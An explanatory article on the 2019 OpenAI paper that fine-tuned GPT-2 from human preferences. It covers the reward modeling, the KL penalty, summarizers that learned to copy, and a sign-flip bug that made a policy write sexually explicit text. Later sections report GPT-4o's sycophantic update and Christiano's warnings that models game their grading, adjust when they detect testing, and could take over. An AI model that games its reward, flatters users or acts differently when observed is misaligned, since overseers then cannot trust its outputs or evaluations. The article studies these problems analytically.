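# Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (Ziegler et al., 2019) and its sign-flip bug

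## How does the method work, and in what sense was it the first of its kind?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and six colleagues at the AI company OpenAI, describes a way to train a language model on people's choices between samples of its writing. A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and it can write by sampling from those probabilities. The preprint appeared on 18 September 2019, and a revised version followed on 8 January 2020. The method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The paper also reports, in one paragraph, a coding error that reversed the reward in one training run. The resulting model wrote fluent text of a kind the researchers had told their labelers to reject.

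The language model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of web text. This training produces fluent writing, but its tone and accuracy reflect the text the model learned from. Reinforcement learning pushes a program, called the policy, toward particular results by giving each result a number, called the reward, and making high-reward actions more frequent. Here, an action is the choice of a token, and an episode is one opening with one continuation.

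Nobody has a formula for a good summary, and the main experiments ran to about 2 million episodes, too many for people to score. Ziegler et al. therefore trained a second network, the reward model, on a few thousand to 60,000 human choices, and used its scores in place of human ratings.

Ziegler and colleagues were motivated by AI safety. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Earlier research on learning human preferences had mostly used simulated environments, such as Atari games and robotics tasks. But people express their values in words, and two proposals for supervising very capable AI systems depend entirely on words. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question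 with help from AI assistants that work on parts of it, and a model then learns from the answers. Ziegler and colleagues presented their experiments as a step toward such methods. They also had a more practical reason. Training a system to score well on the automatic formulas then used to evaluate summaries could make its summaries worse.

### From human choices to a reward

The language model takes an opening, such as a passage from a novel, and writes four continuations. A paid labeler from the company Scale AI then picks the best. In one task "best" meant most positive and happy, and in another it meant most vividly descriptive. Two further tasks asked for summaries of news articles and of Reddit posts. Showing four options uses a labeler's time better than showing two, because the labeler reads the opening only once. The authors first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but dropped them because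 two good labelers would often use the scale differently and because labelers' scores drifted as the model changed during training.

The reward model r starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Its input is the opening together with one continuation y, and its output is the score r(x, y). Training treats the four scores as a prediction of the labeler's choice. The predicted probability that the labeler picks continuation b is

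P(b) = exp r(x, y_b) / Σ_i exp r(x, y_i)

which is the function known as the softmax. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is −log P(b), averaged over all the recorded choices. If the four scores are equal, the labeler's pick has a predicted probability of 25% and the loss is 1.39. Raising the score of the picked continuation by 1 lifts the probability to 48% and cuts the loss to 0.74.

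The paper's equation for the loss lacks a minus sign. Taken literally, it would make training push the score of the preferred text as low as possible. This is almost certainly a misprint rather than a second bug, since labelers strongly preferred the policies trained on these reward models to the original GPT-2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose approach the paper follows, includes the minus sign in its version, and *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restates the loss as a negative log-likelihood.

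The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. People's choices therefore don't determine the reward's zero point, as Christiano and colleagues had noted of their own setup. Ziegler and colleagues shift and rescale the reward model so that its scores for the original model's continuations have mean 0 and variance 1. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the code OpenAI released, found that the code does this with one multiplier and one offset, before and again after the reward model's training. A score of +2 is then two standard deviations above the original model's average.

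### Training the policy

The policy π begins as another copy of the starting model, and a frozen copy, the reference model ρ, is kept for comparison. In each episode, the policy writes a continuation and the reward model scores it. A continuation with no period in the required place (between tokens 16 and 24, in the two style tasks) gets a fixed score of −1 instead. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of tokens in texts that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in texts that did worse. PPO gives no credit for moving a token's probability by more than about 20% on any one batch of samples, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much.

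Ziegler et al. tried to have the policy and the reward model share one network but could not make it work. They had at most 60,000 human choices for training the reward model, compared with 2 million episodes for training the policy. Keeping the shared network good at both tasks meant training on the same choices many times, which caused it to overfit to them.

What PPO maximizes is the reward model's score minus a deduction:

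R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

The deduction is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and nothing is deducted. If the policy has made the text about 2.7 times as probable, the logarithm is 1 and the deduction is β. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The code applies the penalty at each token but adds the reward model's score only once, at the end. It is easy to get the sign wrong here, and the worked example in Hugging Face's write-up adds the KL term where it should subtract it.

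The penalty serves three purposes in the paper. It keeps the policy's writing varied, because a policy that put all its probability on one continuation would incur a large penalty. It also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable. The reward model was trained on text much like the reference model's, so a high score for very different text may well be a mistake. In the style tasks, the penalty is also part of the task. Labelers were told to judge happiness or vividness, and the method relied on closeness to ρ to make the continuation coherent and relevant to the opening. Without the penalty, the policy produced gibberish that received high scores.

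### What the training aims at

For a given reward model and a given β, the best possible policy has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β(log π* − log ρ + log Z). Substituting this into the average of R over the policy's samples cancels the terms in ρ and leaves β log Z − β KL(π, π*). The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* maximizes this average. Lambert, in the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls this optimum the "reward-tilted reference", in which each text's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward.

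A small example with invented numbers shows the tilt. Suppose that an opening has only four possible continuations and that β is 0.5.

| Continuation | Probability under ρ | Reward r | Factor exp(r/β) | Probability under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.70 | 0 | 1 | 6.0% |
| Cheerful | 0.20 | +2 | 54.6 | 94.0% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.0999 | −3 | 0.0025 | 0.002% |
| Gibberish | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 | 0.0009% |

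The optimal policy is the mixture in the table, which gets an average reward of 1.88 minus a penalty of 0.65, for a net of 1.23. A policy that always wrote the cheerful continuation would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 0.80, for a net of 1.20. With β at 2, the optimal policy would shift much less toward cheerful text, writing neutral text 55% of the time and cheerful text 43%.

The gibberish row matters for what went wrong later. In this example the reward model gives gibberish the same score as neutral prose, so the reward does not favor one over the other. Gibberish stays rare only because neutral text is 7,000 times as probable under ρ, and with equal rewards that ratio is the same for any positive β.

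In practice, training only approaches the optimum. In a test that used an automatic sentiment score instead of human judgments, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after 2 million continuations, though more training largely closed it.

### Setting β, and when to ask the labelers

With β fixed, runs that differed only in their random seed could end up at quite different KL divergences from ρ, which made them hard to compare. For the two style tasks, the authors set a target KL divergence and let β vary. A controller measures the current KL divergence and computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target. It clips the error to the range from −0.2 to 0.2 and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped error. If the target is 10 and the measured value is 15, the error of 0.5 clips to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the measured value is 9, β falls by 1%. Lambert notes that PPO's inventors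 had already described a cruder version, which doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target.

The target KL divergence was 10 nats for the happy continuations and 6 for the descriptive ones. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, which averages to a factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens. For summaries, the authors kept β constant at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

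Human choices can be collected offline or online. In offline collection, labelers judge only samples from the starting model, before the policy's training begins. This is simple, but during training the policy's text drifts away from the samples the reward model learned from. In online collection, labelers judge fresh samples from the policy throughout training, and the reward model is periodically retrained on the enlarged set. Christiano and colleagues had found that online feedback prevented their game-playing policies from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

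Collecting labels during training made the system more complex. Scale AI had to return labels within about half an hour, quality control suffered, and a bug in any component would break the whole process. Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting labels both during training and beforehand, and planned to use a compromise in future work. They would collect a large batch of choices, train the reward model on it, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect another batch from the new policy.

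### What was new

Each main component of the method existed before September 2019. The paper's conclusion describes the work as extending earlier reward learning with pretrained models and the KL penalty.

The method of learning a reward came from earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, three of whom (Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) also co-wrote the 2019 paper. In their experiments, which did not involve language, people compared one- or two-second video clips of Atari games and simulated robots. A reward function fitted to those comparisons could train behaviors such as a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

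The strongest challenge to a plain claim of "first" is *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, a translation study that Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published in 2018. University students judged 800 machine translations from German into English, with one group rating translations on a five-point scale and another choosing between pairs. The researchers fitted a reward model to each kind of judgment and used it to train the translation system by reinforcement learning. BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the pairwise choices. The researchers had therefore already used a reward learned from human comparisons to train a system that writes text, though ratings worked better in their study.

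Kreutzer and colleagues' system was a recurrent network built only for translation, and it had no KL penalty. They also worried about text outside the reward model's range, so they sampled conservatively, close to the system's most probable output.

The penalty comes from a separate line of work. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to write melodies and molecular formulas while penalizing divergence from a frozen pretrained copy. Their objective matches that of Ziegler et al. up to a scaling constant, but they designed the rewards by hand, using rules of music theory for the melodies. In July 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They did not fit a reward model to comparisons, and instead took rewards from signs in the conversation,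 such as the user's sentiment and how long the user kept talking. They argued that asking people for explicit feedback does not scale.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) published a similar method, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, in the same month as OpenAI. They learned a reward from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and their best version used BERT, a large pretrained language model, to read the text. But they kept BERT frozen and used it only to judge summaries. They used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller component that selects sentences from the article.

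Ziegler and colleagues appear to have been the first to combine a large, general-purpose pretrained language model, a reward learned from human comparisons of the model's own writing, and reinforcement learning against that reward while keeping the model near its starting point. Lambert calls theirs "the first RLHF-on-LMs paper", which is fair if a language model means a general pretrained model like GPT-2, but wrong if it means any network that produces sentences. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) doesn't make this distinction and lists the paper with the translation work as one of several initial applications.

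The narrower claim is still substantial. Earlier language systems had each served a single purpose. Because this method started from a general model, it could be applied to four tasks by changing little beyond the source texts and labeler instructions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the method's penalized objective as the standard formula for RLHF.

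## What did the experiments find, and what were the labelers rewarding?

Labelers preferred the trained models to the starting model by wide margins in all four tasks. In the two style tasks, the models seem to have learned roughly what the researchers wanted. In the two summarization tasks, the models mostly learned to copy sentences, and labelers preferred the copied text even to human-written summaries.

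### Happy and descriptive continuations

For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues took excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and had GPT-2 continue each one for 24 tokens. Before any reinforcement learning, they trained GPT-2 on BookCorpus with ordinary next-token prediction, so its continuations already read like fiction. They call the starting model, which has had no training on the task itself, the zero-shot model. To compare two models, they showed labelers two continuations from each model, in random order, for each of 1,024 test-set excerpts and took the majority verdict of three labelers.

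A model trained on 5,000 human choices beat the zero-shot model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Extra data made almost no difference, as the same model still won 48% and 47% of the time against one trained on 20,000 choices. Collecting choices during training did not help either. The first model won 50% and 48% of the time against one trained on 5,000 choices collected that way.

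The researchers also tried an automatic measure of positivity. They trained a small network to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews and used its score as the reward for another policy. In 77% of cases, labelers preferred the policy trained on a few thousand human judgments over this one. A favorable product review has little in common with a happy scene in a novel, which may explain why the classifier worked less well. The result is a small example of why it can help to ask people even when a plausible automatic measure exists.

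The same classifier served as a simulated labeler that always chose the text with the higher score. In that test, the method needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. This doesn't contradict the 5,000 figure, because the simulation measured how high a known score could go, while the human comparison measured only which of two models people liked more.

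The printed samples give an idea of what the policy learned. In one excerpt, three people walk up to a constable at a police station. The zero-shot model continues with neutral dialogue. In all three of the trained model's continuations the constable smiles, and in one he is "obviously pleased to see them". Three samples are too few to show that the model relied on a formula, but a smile is an easy way to convey happiness within 24 tokens. The figures also lack error bars, because the researchers had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs.

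The style results have held up in one independent reproduction. In their 2023 write-up for Hugging Face, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra reported learning curves nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code, although they had to replace some of OpenAI's original data, which had been lost, with similar data. The match depended on details such as the implementation of Adam, the algorithm that updates the network's parameters. PyTorch's standard version handles one small constant differently from the TensorFlow version that OpenAI used. In the first two rounds of updates, PyTorch's version moved the policy about six times as far, as measured by approximate KL divergence, and the problem was worse in larger models. Learning curves track scores during training, so the reproduction supports the account of the optimization more than the claim that readers like the result.

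### Summaries that copy

For the summarization tasks, the model read up to 500 tokens of a Reddit post or a CNN or Daily Mail article and wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. Both datasets include reference summaries written by people, which are the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") lines that posters add on Reddit and the highlights that the news sites publish with their articles. The main model learned from 60,000 human choices collected during training and never saw the reference summaries.

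Ziegler and colleagues compared their summarization model, trained with reinforcement learning, with several alternatives. One was a supervised model trained to imitate the reference summaries. Another started from that supervised model and went through the same reinforcement learning. The simplest, lead-3, copies the first three sentences of the text. Each comparison used 1,024 texts and the majority verdict of three labelers.

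| Main model compared with | Wins on Reddit | Wins on news |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot model | 96% | 91% |
| Supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Supervised model plus reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% |
| Same method, 60,000 choices collected offline | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 choices | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, 15,000 choices | 79% | 47% |
| Reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Lead-3 | 45% | 40% |

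Online collection seems to have mattered for summarization, unlike in the style tasks. The effect of more data is unclear, since on the Reddit data the main model lost to the one trained on half as many human choices but easily beat the one trained on a quarter as many. The authors attribute this to noise.

The last two rows are strange because the main model beat human writers on 96% of Reddit posts but lost to a rule that needs no model, which won 55% of the time on Reddit and 60% on news. ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, ranked the models differently, placing the main model below the supervised one on both datasets.

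This is because the main model also mostly copied from the source. The table below gives the share of summary sentences that appear word for word in the source, and the results of the authors' check of whether 30 summaries per dataset made only statements the source supports.

| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
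| Zero-shot model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised plus reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Main model | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| People (references) | 1% | 3% | not checked | not checked |

The main model's summaries stayed true because it copied text from the source. The supervised models paraphrased badly, often swapping names or joining parts of different sentences into a false one. A reader who wanted a reliable summary would have been right to choose the main model.

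Ziegler et al. call their models "smart copiers" because the models sometimes skipped the start of the text when copying. On news articles, the summary began with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with an uninformative label and a colon. On Reddit, the rate fell from 28% to 0.2% for posts that opened with words like "hi" or "okay". But the zero-shot model skipped such openings too, so the reward model may have only encouraged copying in general.

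When Huang, Liu and von Werra ran OpenAI's summarization code, the reward went up, but the summaries showed signs of overfitting rather than the copying that the 2019 paper describes. They found the training slow and brittle, and left summarization out of their reproduction. A single run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000 at the cloud prices they quote. One reported run on replacement data doesn't refute the copying result, but the evidence for that result comes from OpenAI's own experiments.

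### Why labelers chose the copies

OpenAI offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. OpenAI instructed labelers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text, but gave them no instruction against copying. The zero-shot model occasionally copied, labelers picked those summaries because they were accurate, and training then made copying more common. On this explanation, the labelers followed their instructions, and the instructions were at fault.

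The other explanation is that labelers were using copying as a shortcut. Checking a paraphrase against an article takes time, whereas a copied sentence is easy to recognize, so labelers who want to work fast can select whichever summary copies. The main evidence is that they preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. Ziegler et al. thought the references were also accurate and captured the overall message better. If so, accuracy alone would not explain the preference. Online collection made the shortcut harder to catch in time, because some of a poor labeler's choices could already be in the training data when the company supplying the labels identified the problem.

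Agreement rates give some further evidence. After the experiments, two authors each labeled 100 sets of four texts per task that several labelers had also judged.

| How often two people chose the same text | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% |

Even the authors, who knew what they wanted, disagreed with each other about four times in ten. The labelers' choices were much noisier, though still well above chance. If labelers were applying the authors' standard carelessly, a labeler should agree more often with an author than with another labeler. This was true for happy text. On Reddit summaries, labelers agreed more with each other than with the authors, as they would if they shared a standard of their own. This reversal could be chance, since the margins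 of error are a few points either way. The check also used only texts from the zero-shot model, which seldom copied whole sentences.

This affects every preference figure above, because the labelers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained them. The authors call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the policy has learned to produce what these labelers pick, not that what they pick is good. Training also rewards the policy for exploiting any quirk in how they pick. The authors reported their own judgments instead of the labelers' only in the accuracy check.

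### The 2020 follow-up

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an OpenAI team that largely overlapped with the 2019 one tried to fix the labeling. They switched to the batched collection that the earlier team had planned and worked much more closely with labelers. They paid labelers by the hour regardless of output, trained them on examples with explanations, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before comparing two summaries, labelers had to write down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposes ambiguities that someone who already knows the story would miss.

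Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each choice was between two summaries, so chance agreement was 50% and the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019. But labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true before.

The team trained models of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on Reddit posts. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The larger model did better, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. That rate is much lower than the 96% from 2019 and more believable.

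Copying no longer took over in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. An appendix measures how much of a summary's word sequence follows the post, which was 46% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human choices, 49% for its supervised counterpart and 61% for the model with neither kind of training. Better labeling is one possible reason. Another is that these policies started from a supervised model, as did a 2019 policy that also copied little. But the 2019 labelers chose the heavy copier over that policy 80% of the time on Reddit. Better labeling probably explains the change in what labelers would reward, although the team also changed the model size, the data and the starting point and did not test each change separately.

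The follow-up also weakens some of the evidence for the shortcut explanation. On news articles, the new, carefully trained labelers still preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries. The researchers examined 20 of the 143 cases where this preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. They concluded that the labelers were being reasonable. On Reddit, simple copying did poorly with the new labelers, although the old ones had chosen it over the references 97% of the time. The suspicion that the 2019 labelers were taking shortcuts is therefore much better supported for Reddit than for news, even though the 2020 team had filtered out some of the weaker Reddit references.

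Even with careful labeling, optimizing too hard against the reward model made summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

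### Does the method need reinforcement learning?

In *on learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that OpenAI's work joins "two almost unrelated ideas". One is learning to predict which text people will choose, which is ordinary supervised learning. The other is reinforcement learning, which can raise any score that applies to a whole text, even one unrelated to people. It's unclear from good results with the combination how much each part contributes, and reinforcement learning is the resource-intensive and unstable part. Gwern, another independent writer, had tried the 2019 method on music and found the reinforcement learning frustrating.

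As an alternative, nostalgebraist suggested having people mark the specific wrong tokens, such as a false place name, and training the language model directly on those marks. A commenter replied that some rule would still have to turn the marks into a training signal, which makes the proposal look like the same method with a planning horizon of one token. Nostalgebraist partly agreed but pointed out that feedback on every token is quite different from a single score at the end.

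Marking tokens works better for false statements than for omissions, because when a summary misses the main point, there is no wrong token to mark. In the 2020 study, the gains over supervised models were largest in coverage (how much of the important information a summary contains), so labelers marking tokens might have missed much of the improvement.

The follow-up contains evidence that supports nostalgebraist's view. It tested best-of-N, in which the supervised model writes N summaries and the procedure keeps the one the reward model scores highest, with no reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that labelers judged these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning at the same average reward. Best-of-N also has a smaller KL divergence from the supervised model. It is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 nats when N is 64, while the final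 trained policies had moved 14 and 18 nats. The quality therefore seems to come mainly from the reward model. Reinforcement learning saves compute when the model is used, since the trained policy writes one summary while best-of-N has to write dozens.

Nostalgebraist also complained that the same labelers had again both supplied the training data and judged the final results, so it was hardly surprising that they liked a model tuned to their own choices. The agreement figures partly answer this, because they link the labelers' judgments to those of researchers whose choices were not the main source of training data. The 2019 experiments could not pass such a check.

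### Later cases of training for approval

The same difficulty later appeared in ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of its main models. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

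The evaluation had the weakness that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned about. Users in a small test liked the new version and the automated tests looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and launched the update, began withdrawing it three days later, and eventually called the launch "the wrong call". OpenAI's early assessment attributes the problem to several changes made at once, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause. Still, as with the Reddit summaries, the raters were satisfied with results that did not satisfy the people who knew what the model was for.

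Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the 2019 and 2020 papers, now sees a much larger danger in this kind of training. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he argued in part that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he added that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants.

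In 2019, labelers picked copied sentences, and training made copied sentences more likely. This did not require the model to represent the labelers at all. The result supports the first step of Christiano's argument, that training produces whatever the graders reward, but it is not evidence about models that reason about their graders. Better grading was a large part of the fix in 2020. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for gamed rewards to help for only the next few generations of models, and he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

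## How could a reversed reward produce fluent bad text?

In the summarization tasks, training followed the labelers' choices, which were themselves at fault. In the sign-flip run, the labelers seem to have done their job, but the code reversed what they wanted. Ziegler and colleagues report that they had refactored their code, a reorganization that should have left its behavior unchanged, and introduced a bug that "flipped the sign of the reward" as well as the sign of the KL penalty. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening. The authors were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished.

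### Why the text was explicit

The run belonged to the happy-continuation task, since the paper describes the model as optimizing for "negative sentiment". Reversing a reward for happy stories would most obviously produce sad ones, so the explicit content needs a further explanation. The paper attributes it to the instructions for labelers, who were told to treat a continuation with "sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content" as "strongly negative" and reject it even if its attitude was positive. The instructions for the other three tasks have no such rule.

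The rule probably pushed the scores of explicit text below those of sad text. Labelers could still choose a sad continuation if the other three were sadder, but they should have chosen an explicit one only if all four were explicit. Training the reward model would therefore have lowered its score for explicit text almost every time such text appeared, and a policy trained to minimize that score would have favored explicit text over sad text.

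The starting model must also have been able to write such text. It had been trained on web pages and then on novels, and one of its printed continuations mentions a "sexy little dress", though none of the printed samples are explicit. Explicit text could have been very rare in the starting model's output and still have become all that the trained policy wrote. If the starting model writes explicit text with probability p, a policy that writes only explicit text, with the relative probabilities of those texts unchanged, has a KL divergence of log(1/p) from it. The happy-continuation runs had a KL target of 10 nats, which would allow such a policy even if p were 1 in 22,000. The paper doesn't give the target for the sign-flip run.

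### Which signs did the bug reverse?

The paper's description is puzzling if taken literally. The intended reward is R = r − β log(π/ρ). Reversing each term once gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which is −R. This rewards the policy for low scores and for writing text that is improbable under the reference model. It should produce gibberish, but the paper says that the model was "still regularizing towards natural language". That result fits −r − β log(π/ρ), which reverses the preferences but keeps the penalty.

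A sentence in the same paragraph suggests how to reconcile the two: "Flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text". If "the reward" meant only r, this would be wrong, because the KL penalty would still be there to keep the text coherent. The sentence makes sense if "the reward" means all of R, including the penalty. The bug would then have reversed the whole of R and also reversed the KL term inside it. The KL term changed sign twice and ended up as it began:

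−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

This explanation is an inference, since OpenAI published no code for the bug. OpenAI's public repository for the paper, *lm-human-preferences* (2019), has code for training reward models and policies, but its README doesn't mention the incident. The released code appears to have the right sign. In one log entry that Hugging Face printed from a summarization run, the reward is −0.48, the KL value is 11.37 and the total is −0.82, so the code subtracted 0.34, or 0.03 times the KL value.

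The minus sign missing from the paper's printed loss probably did not cause the bug. In working code, that mistake would have taught the reward model reversed preferences without changing the KL penalty. It could also have led to fluent bad text, but the authors say their bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty.

### The four combinations

The earlier example with four possible continuations shows what each combination of signs favors. As before, β is 0.5 and the numbers are invented. Neutral text has probability 0.70 under ρ and reward 0, cheerful text has probability 0.20 and reward +2, explicit text has probability 0.0999 and reward −3, and gibberish has probability 0.0001 and reward 0.

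| Reward model's score | KL term | What training maximizes | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Penalty | r − β log(π/ρ) | 94% cheerful |
| Reversed | Penalty | −r − β log(π/ρ) | 98% explicit |
| Normal | Bonus | r + β log(π/ρ) | Always gibberish |
| Reversed | Bonus | −r + β log(π/ρ) | Always gibberish |

With the score reversed and the penalty intact, the best policy follows the same formula as before, with −r in place of r. Explicit text gets a factor of exp(3/0.5), or 403, which turns its original probability of 0.0999 into a weight of 40.3. Neutral text stays at 0.70, cheerful text falls to 0.004 and gibberish stays at 0.0001. Dividing by the total makes the policy 98.3% explicit, 1.7% neutral and only 0.0002% gibberish. The penalty depends only on how probable a text is under the two models, so it keeps explicit text fluent just as it does cheerful text.

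If the KL term is a bonus, that formula no longer applies, and the best policy always writes the same continuation. With all of R reversed, always writing explicit text scores 3 + 0.5 × log(1/0.0999), or 4.15. Always writing gibberish scores 0 + 0.5 × log(10,000), or 4.61. Gibberish scores higher, despite its reward of 0, because it is so improbable under ρ.

The margin is small here, but it would be much larger for real text. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, and a continuation in the style tasks has 24 tokens. Suppose a policy always writes the same 24 tokens, and the reference model gives each one a probability of 1 in 50,257. The log ratio is then about 260. According to Hugging Face, the released code starts β at 0.15 for the style tasks, which would make the bonus about 39. The reward model's scores for the original model's text have a standard deviation of 1, so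 even very explicit text could hardly make up the difference.

The controller that raises β when the policy drifts too far would make this worse, because a higher β would mean a larger bonus for drifting. If β rose by the maximum 2% per batch, it would be about seven times as large after 100 batches.

The table shows the best policy for each objective, but training doesn't always find it. In the four-continuation example, gradual training with all of R reversed would probably end at explicit text. The policy starts equal to ρ, so at first the KL term has no effect and only the reversed score changes the policy. Once the policy writes almost nothing but explicit text, any small move away makes the objective worse. The real run could therefore conceivably have had the objective −R and got stuck before reaching gibberish. But "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" says that the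 penalty was still pulling the policy toward natural language, and that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text.

### What happens without the penalty

The paper's samples from policies trained without a KL penalty help to show how much the fluency depended on that penalty. The reward was the score from the Amazon review classifier, with the correct sign. One opening is about a woman's love for a man, and another is about someone who may have been on an aircraft that exploded. The policy continued both with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text an average score of about +8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive.

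Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for varying its output. The text varied a little more but was still gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". To produce fluent text, training had to keep the policy close to ordinary language.

These policies had no KL term, rather than a reversed one, and their reward came from a classifier instead of human choices, so they don't exactly reproduce any row of the table. Still, if a policy drifts into gibberish without a KL term, it should do so even more readily with a reversed one, which rewards strange text. The samples make it hard to see how the sign-flip run could have stayed fluent without a working penalty.

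The penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model on everything that model might write, including text that nobody wants. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that, near the optimum, making bad outputs less likely somewhat lowers the average reward, once the penalty is included.

### What the paper leaves out

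The paper doesn't give the model size, length or β value of the sign-flip run, and it shows none of the output. It also doesn't state whether the bug reversed the fixed score of −1 for continuations without a period in the right place. If it did, such continuations earned +1, and explicit sentences must have scored below −1 before the reversal to beat them.

Data collection was probably online, because Ziegler et al. suggest that letting any labeler stop the training could have prevented the outcome, and this would help only if labelers were seeing the current policy's output. If so, the labelers' work may have made the problem worse. During online training, some of the sets of four continuations contained two from the starting model and two from the current policy, and the labelers' choices could be added to the reward model's training data. Labelers who followed the instructions would have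 rejected the explicit continuations. Each retraining would have given the reward model better evidence against explicit text, and the reversed sign would have made the policy's reward for producing it stronger. More labels, or more careful ones, could not have fixed this.

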